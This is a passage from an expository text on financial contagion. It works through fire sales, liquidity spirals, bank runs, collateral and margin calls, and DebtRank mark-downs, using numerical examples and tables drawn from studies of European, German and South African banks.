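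The 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers gives a much worse figure, but it is harder to interpret. Fleming and Sarkar (2014) estimate that creditors recovered 28 percent of what Lehman owed them. Part of the 72 percent shortfall came from losses that Lehman had incurred before the bankruptcy but not yet recognised. Fleming and Sarkar think the abruptness of the failure may have substantially reduced the value of the remaining assets. Separating these two losses would require knowing what the assets were worth the day before the filing.

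Bennett and Unal's figures are weak evidence that costs jump at default instead of rising from zero in proportion to the gap. The figures give costs relative to assets, and even the cheapest of the 25 failures had a cost above zero. At the median rate, the centre of the five-bank network would incur a cost of about 8 at the moment of default, when the proportional rule gives zero. The evidence is weak because a range of costs across banks does not show how costs change with the size of the gap. A small jump followed by rising costs would fit the figures just as well.

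The choice of rule strongly affects the bound. In their survey, Glasserman and Young suggest handling other rules by setting γ high enough that the proportional rule never overstates what creditors recover. If the jump in costs comes exactly at default, no γ is high enough. They describe Elliott and colleagues' version as milder, since creditors recover all the available assets until those assets fall some way below the debts.

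Suppose the drop comes when assets are 5 percent below debts, and the cost is Bennett and Unal's median of 5.69 percent of assets. The required γ is then about 1.08. With β+ at 0.43 and default probabilities of 1 percent, the limit on the extra expected loss is about 20 percent, instead of 4.2 percent. At the highest cost among the 25 banks, 13.19 percent, γ would have to be about 2.5, and the theorem would give no limit.

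## Fire sales and shortages of cash

A fire sale can cause losses at solvent banks that have lent nothing to the seller, whereas bankruptcy costs destroy value only at banks that default. When a bank needs cash quickly, it sells some of its outside assets, which lowers their price and makes every other holder poorer. If some of these holders then have to sell too, the price falls again.

This breaks the conservation argument, which assumes that outside assets lose nothing beyond the initial shock. Suppose institution i holds hᵢ units of an asset worth 1 each, and sales push the price down to q. (Earlier sections used q for an exponent.) Leaving out default costs, adding up the balance sheets now gives

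final loss = Σ xᵢ + (1 − q) Σ hᵢ

The second term covers both the units that banks sell at the low price and those they keep. Some of this loss may be temporary or a gain for someone else. If the price recovers, the buyers make a profit, and banks that kept their units get the value back unless they have failed in the meantime.

### One asset in a shallow market

A common assumption is that the price falls exponentially with total sales S:

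q = exp(−κS)

The parameter κ measures price impact. With κ = 0.01, selling one unit lowers the price by about 1 percent. Selling S units raises S × exp(−κS) in cash, so a bank that needs 20 in cash must sell about 26 units at a price of 0.77, while one that needs 35 must sell about 72 units at a price of 0.49.

| Cash needed | Units sold | Price | Seller's loss on the units sold | Loss on 100 units held by others |
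|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 25.9 | 0.77 | 5.9 | 22.8 |
| 30 | 48.9 | 0.61 | 18.9 | 38.7 |
| 35 | 71.7 | 0.49 | 36.7 | 51.2 |
| 36.8 | 100 | 0.37 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Sales can raise at most 1/(eκ), or about 36.8, which the seller reaches at 100 units. Selling more brings in less cash because the price falls by a larger percentage than the quantity rises. A bank that needs 40 cannot raise it in this market, however many units it owns.

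When a bank sells units to raise 20, other holders lose more than the seller does on the units it sells. An outer bank in the five-bank network has a net worth of 5, so it would fail if it held more than about 22 units. The threshold in Glasserman and Young's Proposition 1 does not rule out this failure, because the outer bank can fail without having any claim on the seller.

The result also depends on how much time the seller has. If it could raise 35 in two equal sales, with the price recovering fully in between, it would have to sell about 44 units instead of 72. In *Robust Optimal Strategies for Early Liquidation in Financial Systems*, Ahn and Jiang (2026) study a bank that can sell before its debts fall due but doesn't know what other banks will do. In their simplest case, selling half early best protects the bank against the worst behaviour of the others. The problem becomes harder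 if early sales permanently lower the price.

### Sales forced by capital rules

Banks may have to sell assets even when they have enough cash to pay their debts. *Liquidity risk and contagion* (Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin, 2005) models a regulator that requires each bank's equity to be at least a fixed fraction of its assets, valued at current market prices. Cash doesn't count towards those assets, so a bank can raise its ratio by selling assets for cash.

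A small loss can force large sales. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 7, and the required ratio of equity to assets is 7 percent. If it loses 1, its remaining equity of 6 can support assets of only 6/0.07 = 85.7. It has 99, so it must sell 13.3. The bank first sells liquid assets, whose price is fixed, and then an illiquid asset, whose price follows the exponential formula. Each fall in the price reduces banks' equity and may force more sales. The process stops at a price where the market buys exactly the quantity that banks must sell.

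Cifuentes and colleagues simulated ten identical banks with this balance sheet, each of which had lent 30 to other banks and borrowed 30 from them. In the first set of simulations, they closed one bank whose equity was zero, so its creditors would have lost nothing at unchanged prices. No other bank failed when the price was fixed, but when the price could fall and the banks had few liquid assets, the sales often brought down the whole system. Because the banks were identical, usually either all of the others failed or none did.

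In a second set, the first bank left a loss of 30 percent, and the banks started with equity of 8 percent. If the first bank had borrowed from only one other bank, that lender also failed and sold its assets. With two to four lenders, none failed at first, but all had to sell illiquid assets to restore their ratios. Together they sold more than the single lender had, and the lower price caused more failures later. With five or more lenders, each one's loss was small enough to deal with by selling liquid assets. Spreading a loss over more banks can therefore make things worse by creating more sellers. Without price effects, this pattern would have required an implausibly large initial loss of at least four times the first bank's assets.

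Cifuentes and colleagues conclude that requiring banks to hold liquid assets can be as effective at protecting the system as requiring more capital, and sometimes more effective. When prices are falling steeply, a large capital cushion consists mostly of assets that are losing value. Banks also have too little reason to hold liquid assets voluntarily, because much of the benefit goes to other banks.

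Aldasoro and Faia (2015) fitted a model with runs, hoarding and fire sales to European data. In the model, raising liquidity requirements for all banks did not reduce systemic risk and might even have increased it. Setting each bank's requirement according to its importance to the system worked much better.

British regulators have acted as if forced sales were a serious danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. They relaxed the test when share prices fell in the summer of 2002, to avoid forcing insurers to sell. Capital rules may still do more good than harm, since they may also discourage banks from taking risks, an effect that Cifuentes and colleagues left out.

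### The network multiplier and the liquidity amplifier

*An Optimization View of Financial Systemic Risk Modeling* (Chen, Liu and Yao, 2015) separates the effect of debts from the effect of prices. In its model, banks sell assets only to pay debts, and a defaulting bank sells everything.

When a solvent bank that is already selling the illiquid asset loses one more unit of cash, it must sell another 1/q units, which lowers the price by κ. Every other solvent seller then receives less for its sales. The assets of defaulting banks also lose value, so those banks pay their creditors less. Some of these creditors are solvent banks that must sell more to make up the difference.

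Let M be the number of units on which a price fall costs solvent sellers money. It includes all the units they are selling themselves, plus the part of the defaulters' holdings whose losses reach them through unpaid debts. When the price falls by κ, these sellers need another κM in cash. Raising it lowers the price by a further κ × κM, and so on, which gives a total price fall of

κ(1 + κM + (κM)² + …) = κ / (1 − κM)

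Chen and colleagues call this the liquidity amplifier. It grows without limit as M approaches 1/κ, which measures the market's depth. In the one-seller example, M is the number of units sold. At the start, the bank lowers the price by 0.01 for each unit of cash it needs. After it has raised 20, each further unit lowers the price by 0.0135. After it has raised 35, the figure is 0.035, and it grows without limit as the amount raised approaches 36.8.

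Their network multiplier is the matrix (I − A_D)⁻¹, where A_D again covers debts among the defaulters. The same series gives node depth, so no row sum can exceed 1/(1 − β+). The two effects multiply. Suppose M is 72, defaulting banks hold 50 units, and each has a depth of 1.75. If a solvent seller loses one unit of cash, the price falls by 0.035, the defaulters' assets lose about 1.8, and their total shortfalls grow by about 3.1. In a very deep market, the seller's loss would not add to the defaulters' shortfalls.

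Price effects can also produce more than one consistent outcome, even without debts between banks or bankruptcy costs. In an example by Chen and colleagues, two unconnected banks each owe 1 to outsiders. The first has 0.1 in cash and one unit of an illiquid asset, and the second has 0.9 in cash and two units. The price is exp(−S), where S is the total number of units sold, so sales can never raise more than 0.37 in total. The first bank needs another 0.9, so it sells its unit and still fails. The second needs only 0.1 and survives if it sells 0.41 units, at a price of 0.24. But if it sells both units, the price falls to 0.05 and it fails, 0.0004 short.

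### The experiment on German banks

Chen and colleagues then used data on 11 German banks from the 2011 European stress test. They lacked data on individual debts, so they assumed that each bank owed other banks as much as they owed it, and that all these debts were among the 11 banks. They tried three network patterns and varied the share of each bank's assets that was illiquid between 10 and 60 percent, and the price impact between 0.05 and 0.3 percent per €10 billion sold.

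At the lowest values, no shock to Deutsche Bank made any other bank fail. In the benchmark case, 30 percent of assets were illiquid and the price fell by 0.1 percent per €10 billion, which is close to the figure for shares. Deutsche Bank then lost 20 percent of its assets and had to sell about €570 billion of illiquid assets. This lowered the price by 5.7 percent and led to seven failures in all, including its own. Here is how the price fall affected five of the other banks, before any losses on debts:

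| Bank | Claims on other banks, share of assets | Net worth before (€ billion) | Net worth after the price fall | Failed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerzbank | 6.5% | 26.7 | 13.5 | No |
| DZ Bank | 30.9% | 7.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Hypo Real Estate | 2.4% | 5.5 | 0 | Yes |
| HSH Nordbank | 3.1% | 4.4 | 1.8 | No |
| Norddeutsche Landesbank | 24.0% | 4.0 | 0.05 | Yes |

Hypo Real Estate had lent little to other banks, but the price fall alone wiped out its net worth. Although DZ Bank had the largest claims on other banks, fewer banks failed when the shock hit it instead, because it had fewer illiquid assets to sell.

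Small bankruptcy costs also mattered more when asset sales lowered prices. In the network with a core of well-connected banks, Deutsche Bank lost 4 percent of its assets. With fixed prices, more than four banks failed only if creditors recovered less than 61 percent of a defaulter's assets. With the lowest price impact, more than four banks failed even when creditors recovered 93 percent.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The benchmark shock is more than 12 times Deutsche Bank's net worth, although milder shocks also caused many failures in most of the settings. All debts fall due at once, whereas a bank with long-term funding could wait for the price to recover. Every bank also holds the same illiquid asset.

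Thin capital is enough to explain the failures in the benchmark case. If all 11 banks had sold all their illiquid assets, the price would have fallen by about 15 percent. This would have cost the banks €212 billion, and their combined net worth was only €112 billion. The amplifier would have enlarged a further price fall by only about a fifth, so the failures do not come from it growing without limit. In the most illiquid setting, selling everything would have lowered the price by 87 percent, and the amplifier could have grown without limit.

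The difference between the two effects also matters for rescues. Chen and colleagues compare a government that buys illiquid assets from a failing bank at the market price with one that gives the bank the same amount as new capital. Buying assets supports the price more, but new capital helps the bank's creditors more if the network multiplier is large. This is because selling assets at the market price does not make the bank any richer.

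### Sales to restore leverage

A bank may sell assets after a loss to keep its debt in a fixed proportion to its equity, even if no regulator requires this. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, model the effect of such sales on banks that hold the same assets.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 5, so it has 19 of debt for each unit of equity. If it loses 1, its equity falls to 4, which supports only 76 of debt at the same ratio, so it must sell 19 of assets to repay debt. In general, a bank with b units of debt for each unit of equity sells assets worth b times its loss.

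This makes a spiral much more likely than if banks sold only enough to replace lost cash. If banks hold H units in total and the price falls by z, they lose zH and sell bzH, which lowers the price by a further κbzH. Each round is κbH times as large as the one before, so the spiral dies out only if κbH is below 1. With κ at 0.01 and b at 19, that limits the banks' total holdings to about 5 units. Banks that issue new shares, or sell slowly while prices recover, can hold more.

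Estimates of these spillovers are large but uncertain. In a February 2014 draft of their 2013 paper, *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk*, Duarte and Eisenbach estimated that a 1 percent loss on assets would cause further losses equal to 21 percent of the capital of American commercial banks. For broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their clients, the figure was almost 60 percent. In a later draft, Eisenbach and Duarte (2015) describe the method as an extension of Greenwood and colleagues' model that tracks vulnerability over time.

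These calculations take the price impact as given, and doubling it doubles the first round of spillovers. Price impact differs greatly between assets. In slides from 2013, Martin and Eisenbach estimated that in normal conditions investors could sell $7.5 billion of US Treasury securities in a day without lowering the price, but only $125 million of asset-backed securities.

The change in vulnerability over time is probably more reliable than its level, because a constant error in the price impact cancels out. In the published version of the paper, Duarte and Eisenbach (2021) report an index of vulnerability that began to rise quickly in 2004, before most other measures of systemic risk, and had tripled by 2008. Most of the increase came from the speed at which banks reduced their debt and from the concentration of illiquid assets.

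Studying only one type of institution can hide a spiral. Suppose that when banks' sales lower the price, banks respond with further sales that lower it by 0.6 times as much, and that investment funds respond to their own sales in the same way. Each spiral dies out on its own. But if each group's sales also lead the other group to sell, lowering the price by 0.5 times the original fall, the combined factor is 1.1 and every round is larger than the last. This factor is the spectral radius of the matrix of effects within and between the two groups.

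In *Liquidity spirals*, a European Central Bank working paper from January 2026, Wiersema, Kemp and Farmer used eigenvalues in a similar way to study South African banks and investment funds. They found that an analyst who ignores interactions between types of institution, or between channels of contagion, may underestimate a spiral or miss it completely. Stability also depended greatly on how institutions chose to respond to a shortage of cash. Some responses made the system resilient to most shocks but fragile when it did fail.

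### Runs and hoarding

A bank can fail for lack of cash even if it has made no losses. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Ritter, 2019) describes how the shortage spreads. A bank that is short of cash recalls its loans or refuses to renew them. Its borrowers may then run short and recall their own loans. Shortages of cash therefore pass from lenders to borrowers, the opposite direction to losses from default.

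Suppose banks A, B, C and D each have 4 in cash. A has lent to B, B to C and C to D, and the rest of their assets are long-term loans to firms. Depositors withdraw 10 from A. If each bank uses its own cash first, A recalls 6 from B, B recalls 2 from C, and C pays the 2 from its cash, so no bank fails.

Now suppose that each bank is nervous and wants to keep its 4 in cash. A recalls 10 from B, B recalls 10 from C and C recalls 10 from D. D has only 4 and defaults, although every firm is repaying its loans. Low financial connectivity doesn't weaken this contagion the way it weakens losses from default, because outside creditors absorb no part of a recall. A recall shrinks only if a bank is willing to spend cash, and it can grow if a frightened lender demands more than it needs.

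Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011) modelled the collapse of lending between banks in 2007 and 2008 as a funding crisis of this kind. They found that more complex and concentrated networks may be more fragile.

Fire sales make a run more dangerous. Suppose the centre of the five-bank network holds 150 units of the illiquid asset from the worked example and no cash. It has a net worth of 10 and owes 10 to each outer bank. The outer banks can demand their money at any time, and the centre must sell units to pay them. If the centre values its remaining units at 1 each, it is left with the following:

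| Outer banks that recall their loans | Cash needed | Units sold | Loss on the sales | Centre's net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 25.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 30 | 48.9 | 18.9 | −8.9 |
| 4 | 40 | More than the market will pay | – | – |

The centre can survive two recalls but not three. If three outer banks demand their money first, they receive it in full, but the centre is left with assets of 101.1 against debts of 110, so the remaining creditors can recover at most 92 percent. An outer bank that expects the other three to run therefore has good reason to demand its money first, although all four would be repaid in full if they waited. According to Ahn and Capponi's *Efficient Monte Carlo Valuation of Corporate Bonds in Financial Networks* (2026), Veraart (2025) has extended the Eisenberg–Noe model to contagious runs.

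Diamond and Rajan argue in *Liquidity Shortages and Banking Crises* that a bank failure can shrink the pool of cash available to all banks and so cause further failures, even without panic or debts between banks. Shortages of cash and insolvency can cause each other, so it is hard to tell which came first.

Banks may reduce the risk of contagion if they anticipate a general shortage of cash. Ahnert, Durand and Georg, in *Anticipated Financial Contagion*, revisited Allen and Gale's model with banks that anticipate such a shortage when they choose their positions. They found that contagion was rare, but that banks still lent one another more than was efficient when the shortage was unlikely.

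### Margin calls and collateral

Lenders often protect themselves by taking collateral, assets they may sell if the borrower fails to pay. They lend less than the collateral is worth, and the difference, as a share of the collateral's value, is called the haircut. With a 5 percent haircut, an investor with $5 of its own money can borrow $95 and hold securities worth $100.

If the price of the securities falls by 2 percent, the investor's own money falls to 3, which supports only 3/0.05 = 60 of securities. The lender makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the investor has neither, it must sell 38 to repay part of the loan. If the lender also raises the haircut to 10 percent, the investor can keep only 30 and must sell 68. Raising the haircut from 5 to 10 percent would force it to sell half its securities even if their price had not fallen.

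Collateral protects a lender less when other lenders sell the same asset at the same time. Suppose a lender is owed 30 and holds 40 units of the asset from the worked example as collateral. Before any sales, the collateral is worth a third more than the debt, so the loan looks safe. If the borrower fails, selling all 40 units raises only 26.8. If a second lender with the same loan and collateral sells at the same time, each receives 18.

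Collateral can also cause defaults by tying up assets. Ghamami, Glasserman and Young (2022) show that a solvent firm may default because it has pledged its liquid assets to some counterparties and cannot use them to pay others. Such a firm may even benefit when another firm fails, because the failure can release the assets it pledged. In their model, as Ahn and Jiang describe it, firms sell collateral in several rounds, and early sales permanently lower the price for later ones.

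In decentralised finance, programs on a blockchain make loans against crypto assets and automatically sell the collateral once its value falls below a threshold. Aufiero, Bartolucci and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi*, warn that this can speed up a price fall because nobody can intervene. Borrowers usually pledge collateral worth more than their loans, which makes a first sale less likely but doesn't stop a spiral once prices have fallen far enough.

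### Limits that survive

Part of Glasserman and Young's theorem still holds when there are fire sales. Once we know the final price, we can add each bank's loss on the illiquid asset to its original shock and treat the total as a new shock. The limit on node depth, 1/(1 − β+), then applies as before. But the theorem no longer limits the size of the shock, so we also need a limit on how far the price can fall.

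Banks' total holdings of the asset limit the added loss. If all banks together hold H units, the price cannot fall below exp(−κH), so the added loss is at most H(1 − exp(−κH)). With κ at 0.01, this bound is about 1 for holdings of 10 units and about 63 for holdings of 100. An analyst can calculate it without knowing who holds the asset or who owes what to whom.

A stronger condition, κH < 1, ensures that selling more always raises more cash. Ahn and Jiang adopt it for the exponential price function. Chen and colleagues mention a similar assumption in work on when clearing prices and payments are unique, but reject it for their own model because they want to study markets in which buyers have almost disappeared.

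When κH is below 1, the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply a simple limit that they do not state. M cannot exceed total sales, and total sales cannot exceed H, so the amplifier is at most κ/(1 − κH). If a defaulting bank loses one more unit, the defaulters' assets therefore lose at most 1 + κH/(1 − κH) = 1/(1 − κH) in total. Multiplying by the limit on depth gives

increase in total shortfalls ≤ 1 / [ (1 − κH)(1 − β+) ]

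| κH | Price if banks sell everything | Limit for β+ = 0.43 | Limit for β+ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 17.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | none | none |

This limit assumes a single illiquid asset, no bankruptcy costs, and banks that sell only to pay their debts. If banks also sell to restore leverage, the condition becomes roughly b times as strict. The limit is also hard to rely on because κ can change quickly. For example, if banks hold 90 units and κ rises from 0.005 to 0.01 as buyers withdraw, 1/(1 − κH) rises from 1.8 to 10, even though no balance sheet has changed.

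The bound on expected losses weakens further because fire sales make default more likely. Suppose the centre of the five-bank network has a 1 percent chance of direct default under the beta family of losses used earlier. A 3 percent fall in the price of its outside assets reduces its net worth from 10 to 5.5 and raises its chance of direct default to about 8 percent. If the same happened to every bank, the published limit for European banks would rise from 1.75 percent to about 14 percent.

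Capital requirements can also limit amplification. Ritter derives levels of capital that are sufficient to keep a large network stable when defaults and fire sales interact, and finds that the two can greatly amplify each other. The formulas depend on assumptions about how banks sell and how prices respond, so they are no more reliable than the estimates of price impact.

For runs, the limit is the amount of money that creditors can demand at short notice. A bank with at least that much cash never has to sell, but few banks could hold so much, because their business is to fund long-term loans with short-term deposits. A central bank can supply the rest by lending against illiquid assets, which in effect makes them liquid, as Cifuentes and colleagues point out. *Liquidity spirals* (2023), an earlier version of the South African study, found that cash from the central bank could greatly reduce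 the spirals.

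## Losses marked down before anyone defaults

In the basic model, banks take no losses on loans to each other until a borrower defaults, even if that borrower has lost almost all its net worth. A real lender would worry sooner, because a borrower with a net worth of 1 is much more likely to default after its next loss than one with a net worth of 10. The weaker borrower's debt is therefore worth less to anyone who has to sell it or mark it to market, which means reporting it at its current value.

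In the financial crisis, these revaluations caused roughly two thirds of the losses tied to the risk that the other side of a contract wouldn't pay, and actual defaults caused about one third, according to the Basel Committee (2011). Visentin and colleagues report that Britain's Financial Services Authority put the share from revaluations at four fifths. They add that banks make this adjustment mostly on privately negotiated derivatives, and do not mark ordinary loans to one another to market. The estimates don't show how often one bank's mark-down led to another's.

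Unlike in a run, the lender leaves the loan in place and only values it at less.

### A cushion and a slope

Glasserman and Young add mark-downs to the clearing model with two parameters. Creditors value institution i's debts in full as long as its assets exceed its debts by a cushion, a fraction k of those debts. Once the cushion starts to shrink, each further unit of lost assets takes η off the value of the debts. If i's assets are Vᵢ, somewhere between p̄ᵢ and (1 + k)p̄ᵢ, then

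value of i's debts = p̄ᵢ − η[(1 + k)p̄ᵢ − Vᵢ]

Below p̄ᵢ the institution is in default, and each unit lost reduces the value of its debts by 1, or by 1 + γ with bankruptcy costs (earlier sections used k for these costs).

Suppose the centre starts with exactly the minimum cushion. It has assets of 150 and debts of 140, so k is 1/14. A shock of 5 lowers the value of its debts by 5η. Each outer bank holds one fourteenth of those debts and loses 5η/14, or about 0.18 if η is 0.5, even though no bank has defaulted.

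Contagion also becomes slightly easier. By the time the centre defaults, its debts have lost 10η in value, so the shock needed to exhaust the outer banks falls from 80 to 80 − 10η.

The effect on average losses is larger. Suppose every bank starts at its minimum cushion and none ever defaults, so that the basic model would give an amplification ratio of exactly 1. Let mᵢ be the mark-down on i's debts, which is η times everything i loses. Adding up over all banks gives

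Σ mᵢ = η Σ xᵢ + η Σ βᵢmᵢ ≤ η Σ xᵢ / (1 − ηβ+)

In the copy without links, mark-downs total η Σ xᵢ. If we count mark-downs in the same way as shortfalls, the amplification ratio is at most

[1 + η/(1 − ηβ+)] / (1 + η)

With β+ at 0.43 and η at 0.5, the links can increase losses by at most 9 percent. Under the tighter version of the theorem on expected losses, the limit was only 0.75 percent when each bank had a 1 percent chance of direct default.

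The limit on node depth still holds as long as η is at most 1, because a bank then passes on no more than a fraction β of each loss. But the theorem gave a low figure mainly because net worth absorbed most losses before they could spread. Now small losses spread too, so the default probability δ no longer keeps the total low.

Glasserman and Young think this channel is probably much more important than simple domino effects, but they use the model to illustrate it qualitatively and do not estimate k or η.

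### DebtRank

Battiston and four co-authors proposed a different rule, called DebtRank, in 2012. If a borrower loses some fraction of its net worth, its lenders mark down their claims on it by the same fraction. In *DebtRank* (2015), Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues derived a version of this rule from the banks' balance sheets.

Let hᵢ be the fraction of its net worth that bank i has lost. (The previous section used h for holdings of an asset.) Let Λᵢⱼ be i's claim on j divided by i's own net worth:

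Λᵢⱼ = p̄ⱼᵢ / wᵢ

These ratios form the interbank leverage matrix, Λ. If i's claim on j is half of i's net worth, and j loses 10 percent of its own net worth, then i loses 5 percent. Losses spread in rounds:

hᵢ(t + 1) = min{ 1 , hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t − 1)] }

The process starts with h(0) = 0 and the direct losses h(1). The square bracket contains only j's latest loss, so lenders do not count earlier ones again. A bank that has lost everything passes on its last loss and nothing more. Each bank's own debts stay at face value on its balance sheet because it still owes the full amount.

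In the original DebtRank, each bank passes on a loss only the first time it suffers one. Bardoscia and colleagues removed this restriction, and Visentin and colleagues call the result cyclic DebtRank. It never gives smaller losses than the original. The two agree if a single bank takes the shock and there is only one path from it to each of the others.

The original version of DebtRank can miss a lot when a small first loss precedes a large one. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) also found that, under the original, two banks failing together cause less damage than the sum of their separate failures. Even so, *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) calls the original the more widely used version. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) refers to the repeated-transmission version simply as DebtRank,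 so readers have to check which version a study means.

### Two banks that owe each other money

Suppose banks A and B each have outside assets of 100, outside debts of 90 and a net worth of 10. Each also owes the other y. A then loses 1 on its outside assets.

Under Eisenberg and Noe's rules, A absorbs the loss and B loses nothing, whatever y is. Under cyclic DebtRank with y = 5, A has lost 10 percent of its net worth, so B marks down its claim on A by 10 percent and loses 0.5. That is 5 percent of B's net worth, so A marks down its claim on B by 5 percent and loses another 0.25. Each further loss is half the one before it, and the total loss is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

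| Debt to the other bank, y | 5 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, β | 5.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% |
| Limit on depth, 1/(1 − β+) | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Interbank leverage, y/10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Equity lost, Eisenberg–Noe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equity lost, original DebtRank | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| Equity lost, cyclic DebtRank | 2 | 10 | 20 (both banks fail) |

In this example 1/(1 − y/10) takes the place of 1/(1 − β+). With y = 12, each round is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so both banks eventually lose everything, and they would do so after any initial loss, however small. (The original DebtRank stops at 3 partly because it caps each entry of the leverage matrix at 1.)

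For more than two banks, if no bank defaults along the way, the losses converge to

h(∞) = (I − Λ)⁻¹ h(1)

provided that the spectral radius of Λ is below 1. This is the series behind node depth with a different matrix. A bank's debt shares can never add up to more than 1, but its interbank leverage has no such ceiling, because its claims on others can be many times its net worth. Capital therefore has a new role. In the clearing model, more net worth delays default but does not change how much of a shortfall passes on. Under DebtRank, doubling every bank's net worth halves the spectral radius.

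If the spectral radius is above 1, losses grow until at least one bank fails. Removing that bank from the matrix may bring the spectral radius below 1, so the process can stop before every bank has failed.

Losses can be large even when the spectral radius is low. The five-bank network has no cycles, so its spectral radius is zero and no loss can return to a bank that has passed it on. But each outer bank's claim on the centre is twice its net worth. A shock of 5 halves the centre's net worth, so each outer bank marks down its claim from 10 to 5 and is wiped out. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rules, it takes a shock of 80 to wipe out the outer banks.

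Most of this difference comes from an assumption about recovery. This form of DebtRank values a claim at zero once the borrower's net worth is gone, even though the centre would still have 140 to pay debts of 140. If lenders expect to recover a fraction R after a default, we multiply the leverage matrix by 1 − R. With R at 90 percent, the shock of 5 costs each outer bank 0.5 instead of 5. Glasserman and Young's mark-down of 5η/14 is what this rule gives when 1 − R = η/14.

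### Diversification and cycles

Bardoscia and colleagues applied cyclic DebtRank to 183 listed European banks between 2008 and 2013, using 100 possible networks. When all banks lost 0.5 percent of their outside assets, contagion multiplied the direct losses by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. In 2008 this shock was enough to bring losses close to their maximum, while in 2013 it took a shock about five times as large. The calculation assumes zero recovery, so these multiples are probably too high for most kinds of debt between banks.

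*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) studies stability instead of the size of losses. It starts with the 50 largest listed EU banks in 2013, arranged in random networks without cycles, and adds links one at a time, adjusting the amounts so that each bank's total lending and borrowing stay the same. Some networks became unstable with only 3 percent of all possible links. Each bank had diversified and none had become more leveraged, but the new links had created cycles.

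This means that a cap on single exposures does not guarantee stability. Suppose each of eight banks has lent 14.5 percent of its net worth to each of the other seven. All of them comply with a cap of 15 percent, but each bank's interbank leverage is 7 × 0.145 = 1.015, so the network is unstable if recovery is zero. Even a modest recovery rate would make it stable, which is why the paper recommends comparing the largest eigenvalue with estimates of recovery.

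### Which model gives larger losses

Visentin and colleagues proved that for any network and any shock,

Eisenberg–Noe loss ≤ Rogers–Veraart loss ≤ cyclic DebtRank loss

where each loss is the fraction of the banks' total equity that disappears. The first inequality holds because Rogers and Veraart add bankruptcy costs to the same clearing rules.

For the second, both models can be written in the same form. A bank's loss is its direct loss plus, for each borrower j, its leverage towards j times the fraction by which it writes down j's debt. That fraction is the unpaid share of j's debts in Rogers and Veraart's model, and hⱼ in cyclic DebtRank. If j is solvent, the unpaid share is zero and hⱼ is at least zero. If j has lost all its net worth, the unpaid share is at most 1 and hⱼ is exactly 1. The write-down is therefore never smaller under DebtRank, and the argument carries over from one round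 to the next.

The proof holds only if DebtRank assumes zero recovery. With 90 percent recovery and a shock of 80 to the centre, each outer bank loses 1 under DebtRank but 5 under Eisenberg and Noe's rules, which reverses the order. The original DebtRank can break the ordering even with zero recovery. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a bank loses all its equity under Eisenberg and Noe's rules but only 65 percent under the original DebtRank, because its borrower had already passed on a small loss and could not pass on the losses from its later failure.

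The paper's simulations of 50 European banks from 2005 to 2015 followed the same order. In Rogers and Veraart's model, a 1 percent fall in outside assets caused a second round of losses only in the worst periods, such as early 2009. In both versions of DebtRank, vulnerability built up before the crisis and eased later.

The size of the shock mattered too. In one simulated network for the second quarter of 2010, the models gave these results:

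| Fall in outside assets | Models that need a default | DebtRank |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | No significant second round | Visible second round |
| 1.5% to 3% | Depends strongly on which banks fail first | Visible second round |
| Above 3% | Close to DebtRank | Little equity left to lose |

The models give similar results after large shocks because most banks have already failed from their direct losses. The choice of model therefore matters most for small shocks, which are also the most common. But the simulations compare the models only with one another, not with banks' actual losses. DebtRank's larger losses and the absence of amplification in Eisenberg and Noe's model both follow from the models' assumptions.

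### Are the mark-downs real losses?

Lenders may react less strongly to small losses than DebtRank assumes, an objection that Bardoscia and colleagues accept in their 2016 paper. They argue that a small loss barely changes a healthy bank's chance of default but can be decisive for a bank close to failure. If mark-downs follow this pattern, the linear rule gives an upper limit on losses, so a spectral radius below 1 guarantees stability, but one above 1 does not prove instability.

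In the two-bank example with y = 12, suppose lenders mark down a claim by h² instead of h. A loss of 1 at A then leads to total losses of about 1.1, instead of bringing down both banks. But both banks still fail once A's direct loss exceeds about 3.9.

The curve could also bend the other way, because lenders in a panic may react strongly to the first bad news when they don't know how much worse things are. If they mark down claims by the square root of h, a loss of 0.1 at A leads to total losses of about 5.2 even with y = 5, where the linear rule gives 0.2. This case is extreme, but it shows that the linear rule is an upper limit only if lenders don't overreact to small losses.

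Another objection is that mark-downs can be temporary. If the centre loses 5 and later pays its debts in full, the outer banks get back everything they wrote off. In the meantime, the books overstate the loss, because the centre records a loss of 5 and its creditors record a further 5η, although only 5 has disappeared. If the centre's debts really are worth less, its creditors have borne part of the 5, and its shares should have lost less than 5. Many critics of marking to market, including the American Bankers Association in 2008, objected for reasons like these.

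A temporary mark-down can still cause a permanent failure. Suppose regulators require each outer bank to have equity of at least 8 percent of its assets, and each starts with 5/60, or 8.3 percent. If η is 1, the shock of 5 to the centre reduces each outer bank's equity by 0.36. That puts the bank below the minimum, so it must sell assets worth about 1.6. If a fire sale follows, a bank that fails in it will not reopen when the centre repays its debts.

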